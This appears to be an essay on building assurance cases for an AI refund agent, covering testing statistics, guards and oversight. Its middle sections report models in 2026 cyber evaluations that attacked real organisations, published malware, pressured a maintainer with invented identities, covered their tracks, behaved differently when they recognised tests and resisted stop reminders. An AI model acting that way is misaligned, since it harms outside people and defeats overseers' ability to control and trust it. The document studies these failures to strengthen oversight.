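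A failure rate per task is also weak evidence about someone who keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which a developer breaks a dangerous task into steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at each step, and sees no successes. In its example, the task has four steps and the agent fails ten tests at each. If every failure in live use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

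A thief who can resume a half-finished case with the refund agent keeps the progress from earlier attempts. If the case closed after a failed identity check, the existing evidence would support a stronger claim without more tests. But the calculation assumes that success is no more likely in live use than it was from the prepared states, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the tests don't check this assumption.

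Adversaries who adapt can make statistical approval impractical. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports on a statistical gate that was meant to certify at least 80% of clean cases. It never gave false assurance, but only because it certified no cases at all. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger sample would not correct this.

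### Why testing alone can't support very low rates

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate so low that nobody expects one during the service life of an aircraft type. By the same formula, demonstrating this rate through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than three centuries.

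Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by starting from an assumed failure rate. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculate how long a tester would wait on average to see a single failure. The wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

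Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Between those points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimate less than quadrupled. The faults that show up most often get fixed early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed.

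Littlewood and Strigini also derive a rule of thumb for someone who knows only that a system has run for some period without a failure. That person should give it about a 50% chance of running for the same period again without one. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the refund agent would therefore have about a 50% chance of completing the next six weeks' work, another 30,000 tasks, without one. Its chance of completing a year's work, or 240,000 tasks, without a failure would be about 11%.

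Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and take little time to test. They calculate that a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test needs only 16 days of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. The refund agent has some of this advantage, because the retailer can run hundreds of copies at once on stored cases. Littlewood and Strigini revisit the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. Other doubts then limit what the tests can show, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the method for judging each result is correct.

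Judging the results is likely to be the retailer's main cost. If a scorer needs two minutes per task, scoring 30,000 tasks takes 1,000 hours. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the retailer would need about three million tasks and 100,000 hours of scoring. Another language model could do the scoring, but the claim would then depend on how often that model fails to flag a bad refund.

What a test can support depends on the system, the budget and how much people already know about similar systems, so none of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Other writers have credited Littlewood and Strigini with such a limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use, but Littlewood and Strigini reject the attribution. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing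 at its strictest level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Using design knowledge and guards

Aircraft do meet their targets in service, because engineers have reasons besides the tests to trust the software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. A failure-free test of *n* hours then supports a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without a failure, ten times what the test would support by itself.

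Bloomfield and Rushby add a second method, called *bootstrapping*. An aircraft type may need a billion failure-free hours over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, for perhaps 100,000 hours. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing would cover that year. Experience from the first year then supports a longer prediction for the second, and so on. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. Bootstrapping also depends on the future resembling the past, so a software update can invalidate it.

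The method depends on justified confidence in the design. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a system for only a thousand hours can believe its typical time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test. An engineer who has read the few lines of code in the retailer's payment check may have good grounds for such a belief. Nobody can read a language model in the same way, so the retailer has little basis for claiming the tenfold gain for the agent's judgement.

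Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend putting as little trust as possible in the AI component, which they call the *dependability perspective*. Under the contrasting *trustworthiness perspective*, developers try to make the model itself reliable through training and testing. In the dependability perspective, simpler components called guards check what the model does and intervene when it breaks a rule. In one of their examples, AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so the claim that it stays inside the area needs no evidence about how well the AI flies.

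The same approach is less convincing for a self-driving car, because a guard that prevents collisions has to recognise pedestrians and usually needs AI to do it. For the refund agent, checking the $200 limit needs no AI, but judging a photograph of a broken plate does.

A second model could check the photographs, but multiplying the two models' error rates would overstate the benefit. If the agent wrongly accepts 1 claim in 100, and the checking model misses 1 bad claim in 100, the combined rate would be 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. But a well-forged photograph is likely to fool both. If the checking model misses half of the agent's mistakes, the combined rate is 1 in 200, which is 50 times worse. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found a gain in reliability, but much less than independence would predict, partly because some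 inputs are difficult for every version. The retailer should therefore measure the combined error rate directly.

A guard that reacts too easily will block good actions. If the payment check rejects 200 valid refunds a month, managers may start entering their codes without reading the cases. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that both the check and the response add complexity that can introduce new failures.

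### What a hard payment limit establishes

A limit in the payment system can support a stronger claim than any number of tests of the model, provided the retailer states the claim exactly. The National Research Council explains why this matters in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007): "No system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions." For the refund agent, the claim is: *in this release of the payment system, no sequence of requests from the agent can bring total refunds on one order above $200 unless the system has received a valid manager's code for that order.*

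The evidence would be a review of the code and the live settings, plus the attempts to break the limit, which the matrix already requires. All of it would still apply if the vendor replaced the model. A mathematical proof could strengthen the evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a description of the system. It would not reveal that the agent can also send gift cards through a different service.

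The claim doesn't cover undeserved refunds of $200 or less, or codes that managers enter by mistake, so it supports only part of the retailer's main claim. It also limits the loss per order, not the total. With 20,000 tasks a month and one order per task, the agent could in theory pay out $4 million a month without exceeding the limit. A cap on total refunds per day would need its own claim and tests, but would be just as easy to enforce.

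### A procedure for scaling the threshold

Taneja and Weber propose that actions such as destructive commands and changes to access rights should never become automatic, because no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable. That is a sensible policy for deleting a customer database, but it follows from how bad the harm would be and not from statistics. An email is also impossible to take back, and most businesses would let an agent send a delivery update. The retailer should therefore consider severity and reversibility together:

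1. *Describe the worst plausible harm,* from one action and from all the actions the agent could take before someone noticed.
2. *Decide whether the harm can be undone,* by whom and how quickly. A harm that nobody would detect counts as irreversible.
3. *Set the number of failures the organisation will accept in a year,* and divide it by the number of tasks in a year to get the failure rate.
4. *Calculate the tasks required,* starting from three divided by the failure rate. Allow for repeated scenarios, and for scorers who miss some failures.
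5. *Compare that amount with the budget.* If it is out of reach, or if the harm is both serious and irreversible, change the design: remove the permission, enforce a limit, delay the action so that someone can cancel it, or require approval. Then set a threshold for the new control.
6. *Raise the requirements for independence and age with the severity.* The development team can score tests for minor harms, while serious ones need testers who had no part in building the agent and fresh tests after every relevant change.
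7. *Write all of this down before testing starts,* including what happens after a failure.

Applied to the refund agent, the procedure might give these thresholds:

| Failure | Can the retailer undo it? | Minimum evidence | Who tests | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates a refund it could have paid | Yes, within a day | Rate below 5%: 59 clean tasks, or 93 with one failure | Development team | After a change of model or instructions |
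| Pays an undeserved refund of $200 or less | Sometimes | Rate below 1 in 10,000: 29,956 clean, independent tasks | Scorers outside the development team | After a change of model, instructions or tools |
| Exceeds $200 on an order without a code | Sometimes | Code review; the system rejects every attempt to break the limit | Testers outside the payments team | After a change to the payment system |
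| Changes bank details without confirmation | Rarely, once a thief has the money | Code review; the database rejects every unconfirmed change | An outside security firm | After a change to either system, or a year |
| Deletes customer accounts | No | None is enough: the agent has no permission to delete | Testers confirm that the database rejects deletion | After any change to permissions |

The retailer may reconsider its main claim after comparing costs in step 5. If a wrongful refund averages $100, the 24 a year that the claim allows would cost $2,400 a year. Scoring 30,000 tasks at $25 an hour would cost about $25,000, and the retailer would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. A weaker claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would require 2,995 clean tasks and about $2,500 of scoring, but it would allow up to 20 wrongful refunds a month, costing about $2,000 a month.

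The retailer could release the agent on the weaker claim and keep scoring a random sample of live tasks until it had enough evidence for the stronger one. At 2,500 tasks a month, that would take about 11 months if every task were clean, but the vendor replaces the model every four months. The retailer would do better to spend the money on adding the date and price checks to the payment system, since those checks would not need retesting with each new model.

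## Claims about agents that are hard to verify

The retailer can count wrongful refunds, so a larger test gives a better estimate of how often they happen. Other claims are harder to verify because nobody can observe the property directly or because testing may change it. Five come up for almost any agent: that its goals are aligned, that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use, that it is isolated from systems it should not reach, that its logs are complete and truthful, and that people will catch its errors. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations during tests by developers and evaluators, and reports on those attacks give some idea of how these claims fail.

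### The 2026 incidents

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt ruled out internet access, but the machines had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Neither company knew until the review. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

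The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, all with internet access that the institute had deliberately allowed. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

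Both organisations had switched off safeguards that come with the public versions of these models and had asked the models to attack something, so the rates are weak evidence about a refund agent. But the organisations knew far more about their agents than a retailer would, and they still had to correct some of what they believed.

### The agent's goals are aligned

AISI (2026) describes alignment as a model reliably acting as people intend, including by keeping to the limits they set. In a matrix, the evidence accepted for this claim would typically be the agent's written instructions, the vendor's alignment report and a set of harmful requests that the model refused. All three could be satisfactory shortly before a serious failure. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity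 exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told there was no internet access and had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to *biased reasoning* (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and to *recklessness* in pursuing the task.

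Two experiments with Mythos 5 support the new account. In one, researchers showed the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

In the other experiment, researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. They added signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without those signs. It went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22% of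 those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A written argument would have to separate the claim that the agent has no goals besides its task from the claim that it stays within limits while pursuing it. One row of a matrix can easily combine the two. Anthropic found no evidence of other goals in these incidents, but the models clearly exceeded limits that a reasonable person would have recognised. For a refund agent, the claim about limits matters more, because an agent whose only goal is to close complaints could still close them by paying people who aren't owed anything.

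The argument would also make it clear where a step relies on what the agent says about itself. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect small, but an assessor who interviews an agent should expect its answers to depend partly on how the questions describe the audience. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity may eventually provide a check. In this case, they found signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had explicitly called it simulated. However, such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak.

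Better evidence would come from tests in which respecting a limit means failing the task. The retailer could write 200 cases in which no permitted action will satisfy the customer, and check whether the agent escalates them or finds an excuse to pay. It should run each case with and without an explicit option to give up. In one of Anthropic's replays, researchers told another of the models involved, an internal research model, that it could end a broken task without penalty. Every time, it ended the task within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. This is encouraging evidence for a control that is easy to add, but it comes from a single transcript.

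These tests can support a claim about how the agent behaves in the kinds of case the retailer has thought of. The claim "Its goals are aligned" also covers every other case, so the retailer should probably leave it out of the document.

### Its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use

The usual matrix row for this claim would require a pass rate and a statement that the test cases represent live work. The retailer's assurance case already supports that statement with test cases drawn at random from real ones. But even test cases identical to live work can give misleading results if the agent behaves differently when tested.

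*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort a result because the model might behave better, if its training has associated tests with good conduct, or worse, if it treats the people in the test as imaginary. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test will not find every case. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to interpretability tools, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, without writing this, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing.

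This is the main difficulty in interpreting the analyses of the AISI incident that Anthropic and AISI published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic also replayed the most serious run from a point before the attack. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

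The lower figures could reflect better training or greater awareness of being tested. According to Brinsa, Anthropic doubts that awareness explains the difference. AISI considers the cause unclear because, in its own evaluations, the newer Anthropic models mention being evaluated far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes the disagreement as one between these two explanations.

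Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newer model attacks in 5% of replays, recognises 80% of all replays as tests, and never attacks in those. All its attacks then occur in the other 20%, where its attack rate is 25%. If recognition made no difference, the rate would be 5% whether or not the model recognised the test. The overall result is the same in both cases, but the first model is five times as dangerous in real use.

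The same arithmetic limits how much test awareness can explain. If the newer model were as bad as Mythos 5 when it doesn't recognise a test, it would attack in 83% of those replays. It would then have to recognise about 94% of all replays as tests to bring the overall rate down to 5%. That may be possible, so someone has to measure how often the model recognises a test. Separating the replays in which it mentions a test from the rest isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

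Anthropic's September analysis tested models in a simulated copy of its own incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, but the results don't establish that they would have behaved well in a real one.

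Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators not to dismiss such results. In their simulations for AISI, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar but less marked results. The advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to approve an agent, because a model that excuses one attack with a bad argument might excuse another the same way. However, the 30% figure is still not an estimate of what would happen outside a simulation.

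In an assurance case, the retailer would have to write down a side-claim that *the agent's decisions do not depend on whether it recognises a test*. The retailer can gather better evidence for this than a cybersecurity evaluator can, because refund cases are harmless to copy. For example, it can run the agent on live cases while a person makes the actual payment decisions and the payment system returns its normal responses to the agent. The agent then sees real cases and has few clues that its decisions have no effect.

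The retailer can then compare these results with those from the ordinary test. If the agent escalates 12% of test cases but only 5% of similar live ones, something about the test is changing its behaviour. If the two rates match, the retailer has some reassurance about common decisions but still has little evidence about wrongful refunds that happen once in 10,000 tasks. Those could depend on whether the agent recognises that it is being tested, even if escalation doesn't.

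### It is isolated from systems it should not reach

In a claim-and-evidence matrix, the evidence for isolation would typically be a network diagram and confirmation from whoever built the environment. Before July, Anthropic could have filled in that row in good faith and been wrong.

The mistake lasted for months, as the earliest of the three incidents in the July report dates from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other incident of similar severity.

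AISI's incident involved a different kind of failure. The institute knew its agents could use the internet and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It acknowledges it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A matrix row with the entry "internet access: approved" would have been accurate throughout. A written argument would have had to include the reason for the approval, so a reader could have asked whether a reason based on last year's models applied to Mythos 5.

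An argument for isolation also needs evidence that the check covered every machine the agent could use and that nobody has changed the configuration since. Coverage would have mattered for Anthropic because the model reached some of the misconfigured machines only during the exercise, so a connection test from the model's starting point might have passed.

Test runs may also need to be isolated from each other. One agent in AISI's evaluation left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Isolation also matters for the statistics, because the calculations for the refund agent assume independent tasks.

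Isolation is still the easiest of the five claims to test. An engineer can try to connect to forbidden systems from every machine the agent can use, repeat those attempts automatically before each run, and store network traffic logs where the agent can't reach them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and introduced monitoring during runs before resuming most of its work.

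The retailer can test the claim "the refund agent has no connection to the account database" today, because it has only four tools to check and can confirm that the database rejects the agent's credentials. It should distinguish this from the claim "the agent cannot affect the account database", which depends on what people do with the agent's messages. The agent writes to customers and managers, and a manager might copy new bank details from its summary into the database.

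### Its logs are complete and truthful

In a matrix, a sample log, a retention policy and a statement that the system records every tool call would probably be enough to support a claim about the agent's logs. An assurance case would need separate claims for different parts of the log, because some entries are much more trustworthy than others. The payment system's record that it paid $60 comes from software the agent doesn't control, but the agent's explanation that it paid because the goods arrived broken is only its own account.

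Relying on such an account is risky. In its written reasoning, for example, Mythos 5 described the internet as simulated for most of the run, despite outputs that copies of the same model recognised as real. Anthropic later tested several monitors on its incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but a new one that examines a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

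An agent may also alter records it can edit. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own incidents, but AISI's incident is a good reason to store logs where the agent has no permission to write.

Summaries can lose information without any intent to deceive. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a point in the AISI run where the AI that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning appears to have refused to process a passage about deceiving people. The refusal replaced the reasoning an investigator would most want to read. Anthropic's first search had a different kind of gap. Every transcript it examined could have been complete, but a whole set of relevant transcripts was missing.

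#### What a complete log can establish

Even a perfect log leaves some questions unanswered, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Xiaowei Huang, 2026) examines which ones. Huang, of the University of Liverpool, applied several methods in turn to 456 published *trajectories*, each the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. In these runs, an agent handled phone company support cases for a simulated customer.

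| Method added | What it checks | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Whether the run reached the required outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent broke any of 19 rules taken from the company's policy | 391 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own readings justified certain actions | 401 |
| Failure monitor | Whether the start of the run resembles runs that ended badly | 407 |

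One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line once it has seen that the contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

In another run, the agent checked a customer's data usage twice, found that the customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and told the customer that plenty remained. It then sold the customer an extra gigabyte for $2. The rule checker found nothing wrong because the agent had checked usage before the sale, as the policy required. The support check flagged the sale because the agent's readings contradicted the reason for it.

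Huang stresses that the remaining 49 runs are not evidence of compliance, because a failure that none of the methods looks for would not be flagged. The 407 flagged runs are also not a count of unsafe runs, because many of the broken rules concern the order of diagnostic steps and the failure monitor raises some false alarms.

Huang also notes that if two runs would produce the same log, and a claim is true of one but false of the other, no method that uses only the log can judge both correctly. Suppose the retailer's order record gives a delivery date of 3 May. If the parcel arrived that day, a particular refund is too late, but if it arrived on 13 May and the courier entered the wrong date, the refund is valid. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so the retailer needs another source, such as a photograph of the delivery, to tell them apart.

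Logs of this kind can therefore show that an agent kept a written rule in the recorded runs, as it did for seven of the phone company's rules, but not that the records match the facts, that the rules cover everything important, or that the agent will behave the same way next month. Huang gets a stronger result for the contract rule by adding a check that rejects forbidden restorations before they happen. The check rejected all 30 in a replay, which supports a guarantee for a system with that check, as long as every restoration goes through it. The replay doesn't show what the agent would have done after the refusal.

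The study uses one set of runs, one interpretation of the policy, and simple substitutes for some published methods. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A newer model may break fewer rules, but the limits on what a log can show would be the same.

#### When someone damages the log

The September 2026 preprint *Adversarial Evidence-Plane Robustness for Bounded Agent Assurance* examines what happens to assurance claims when the evidence itself is under attack. It applies 14 kinds of damage to the evidence in each of three cases where the truth is known, producing 42 damaged cases. For each damaged case, it evaluates claims about whether the agent deviated from what it should have done, what sequence of actions it took, and where containment held or failed. It then compares the 126 results with the strongest conclusions that the surviving evidence can justify.

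| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and as strong as the evidence allowed | 56 | 44% |
| Weaker than necessary, but safe | 47 | 37% |
| Claimed something the evidence did not support | 23 | 18% |

The study missed its target of zero unsupported claims. Of the 23 it found, 19 concerned the sequence of actions. Most of these seem to have come from judging the whole sequence when only part of the evidence was damaged. For example, a refund case with ten steps might lose its record of step six. It would be false to say that nothing about the case can be reconstructed, because the surviving entries could still show who received the money at step ten. It would also be unjustified to claim that step six was harmless, since its record is missing.

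These figures don't measure how often real logs mislead assessors, because the researchers chose both the cases and the damage. Each attack was also "single-operator", which probably means that it made one kind of change, whereas a real intruder could delete some entries and forge others. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers class two of the 23 unsupported claims as possible errors in their own scoring. The retailer could still easily borrow the method by deleting or altering a few entries in copies of its logs, giving the copies to the people who investigate complaints, and checking whether their conclusions go beyond what the remaining evidence supports.

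During ordinary operation, the retailer should number the log entries so that gaps are visible, and compare the payment system's log with the bank statement every day. A refund that appears on the statement but not in the log shows that the log is incomplete. The retailer has no similar comparison for checking the reasons the agent gives.

### People will catch its errors

An approval policy, training records and a log of approvals would typically count as sufficient evidence of human review in a claim-and-evidence matrix. These show that people review the agent's actions, but not how many errors the reviewers catch or whether they catch them early enough to help.

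In the AISI case, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the team stopped every run within an hour. The person who refused the malicious code had no role in the evaluation, and another member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

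The maintainer's refusal is almost worthless as statistical evidence that people catch such things. One catch in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The count also suffers from selection bias, because it leaves out errors that everyone overlooks.

The claim depends on the share of an agent's errors that approvers notice. AISI's report gives no such figure, and one from another workplace would be a poor substitute because the rate will vary with workload, the kind of error and how the agent presents its case. The retailer can measure its own rate by planting errors, as it does with its scorers. Suppose the 1,000 cases that managers receive each month include 60 planted ones in which the agent's summary wrongly supports a refund, and managers reject 51 of them. The detection rate is then 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 92%.

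If the agent wrongly recommends a refund in 20 of the month's genuine cases and managers catch 85% of these errors, they would still approve about three of the refunds, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 5.2. Three is more than the main claim allows in a month.

A written argument would expose several assumptions behind that figure. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Managers who know about the exercise may read more carefully while it lasts. They may also do worse on the two hundredth case of a busy day than on the tenth, so the retailer should spread the planted cases across shifts and seasons. The estimate also covers only the cases that reach a manager, not the refunds the agent pays by itself.

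Noticing an error is also not enough if the agent carries on. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 transcript reminding the model to deal only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), once the attack in the AISI incident was under way, Mythos 5 abandoned it in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that real developers were involved.

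A message to the agent is therefore an unreliable way to stop it. The retailer should give managers a control that revokes the agent's payment credentials, and test it on a live system during a quiet hour. The retailer should record the time from a planted error to an alert, from the alert to a decision, and from the decision to the last payment. If these times total 40 minutes, the agent can complete about 18 more tasks at its usual rate before anyone stops it. That delay is tolerable for $60 refunds but probably not for changes to bank details.

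### Which claims can be tested

None of the five claims falls entirely into one category, so the table divides each into narrower claims that the retailer could put in its document, claims that need an assumption stated beside them, and claims that no available test can support.

| Claim | Testable now | Testable only under stated assumptions | Not yet testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals are aligned | It keeps to a named limit in test cases where doing so means failing the task | It keeps to that limit in live work, *if* the test cases resemble live ones and it does not react to being tested | It will respect people's intentions in every situation |
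| Its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use | Common decisions, such as escalation, occur at similar rates in tests and live work | The rate of rare failures carries over, *if* recognising a test does not change the agent's decisions | How a model that often recognises tests would behave if it never did |
| It is isolated from systems it should not reach | Named systems reject connections from every machine the agent can use | It stays isolated between checks, *if* nobody changes the configuration and monitoring covers every route | It cannot affect those systems through people who act on its messages |
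| Its logs are complete and truthful | Payments in the log match the bank statement | It followed company policy, *if* the records match the facts and the written rules cover the policy | Its written reasons are the real causes of its actions |
| People will catch its errors | Managers reject a measured share of planted errors, and can cut off payments within a measured time | They reject a similar share of real errors, *if* planted ones are equally hard to spot | They will notice a kind of error that nobody has thought of |

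## Reviewing the evidence and deciding when approval lapses

An assessor reviewing the refund agent's file has to separate the claims that tests support from those that rest on an assumption or can't yet be tested. The assessor must then use this to decide what the agent may do and specify which changes would end that permission.

### The assessor's procedure

The GSN standard uses a four-stage review that the safety engineer Tim Kelly proposed in 2007. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the stages: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the author has expressed enough of the argument for it to be judged, then criticise it. The last stage matters most, but tired reviewers may never reach it. An air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to search it for the reasoning may end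 up commenting on its presentation instead.

The refund agent's file is much shorter, so the assessor can begin with *scope*. The file lists four tools, but someone may have connected a gift-card service for the summer sale, so the assessor logs in and lists the credentials the agent holds today. The assessor also compares the claim with the approval the retailer wants, because a claim about refunds can't support a request to let the agent "handle customer service".

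Next, the assessor *samples the evidence at source* by choosing records and fetching them from the system that made them. The Nimrod's independent adviser skipped this step. Suppose the assessor picks 60 of the 30,000 test tasks at random and rebuilds each one from the payment log. If 5% of the records were missing, duplicated or cut short, the sample would include at least one faulty record about 95% of the time.

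Random sampling is unlikely to catch the few bad refunds that the scorers missed. If they missed three in 30,000 tasks, re-scoring 300 random tasks would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of them. The assessor should re-score the tasks where mistakes are most likely, such as those about late returns. If 600 of the 30,000 tasks were about late returns, one person could read them all in 20 hours.

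The assessor then *looks for defeaters*, preferably before reading the ones the retailer has already answered. A useful way to record the result is to colour each claim by the strength of its evidence, as a reviewer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did after reconstructing the safety argument behind current alignment assessments. The reviewer used red for claims that might fail in the near future, blue for uncertain ones and green for strong ones. For the refund agent, the $200 limit would be green. The claim that test messages resemble live ones would be red, because customers can change their wording next week.

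The Redwood reviewer also suggests checking an alignment test by finding out whether the model is capable of fooling it, or by planting misbehaviour in a similar model and seeing whether the test catches it. The assessor can easily copy the second method by asking an engineer to build a faulty refund agent that accepts any late return if the customer mentions a bereavement, and putting it through the same test. If the faulty agent passes, the test can't detect that fault in the real agent either.

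Some objections will remain open, and the assessor should *record the disagreement*, as OpenAI's dissenting reports are meant to do. Suppose one assessor accepts the evidence on late returns and another doesn't. The record should say that they disagree about whether customers share wording that works, and that reading 200 recent late-return cases would help to settle it. Writing "moderate confidence" instead would hide the disagreement from the approver.

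Reviewers can accept, limit or refuse the agent's use. A limit should remove the uses that are in doubt. If the doubt concerns late returns, sending every late return to a manager would remove those decisions from the agent. Cutting the agent from 20,000 tasks a month to 5,000 would reduce the loss but leave the evidence just as weak. Reviewers who refuse should state what evidence would change their decision, because insufficient evidence doesn't show that the agent is unsafe.

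### How reviews go wrong

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. They combined what they found with fallacies from general works on logic and sorted the result into groups, for engineers with no training in argument. Four kinds of fallacy would be easy to commit in the refund agent's file:

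| Kind of fallacy | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The agent is safe because it passed a thorough test, and the test was thorough because a safe agent passed it |
| Omission of key evidence | The file reports one clean run and leaves out two earlier runs that found bad refunds |
| Misplaced appeal to authority | A large bank uses the same model |
| Ambiguous language | "Task" means a case in the claim and a message in the results |

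The omitted runs would distort the evidence most, because an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-task test in one attempt but about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three. The assessor can ask for a list of every run and compare it with the vendor's bills for model use.

Knowing the fallacies doesn't help a reviewer spot a false premise. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly counteract MCAS, and reasoned soundly from that assumption to a design that relied on one sensor.

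Some researchers have tried to replace part of the reviewer's judgement with a calculation that assigns a degree of confidence to each item of evidence and uses these to work out the confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Proponents usually supported a method with an example where it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and showed that the methods could also give implausible answers.

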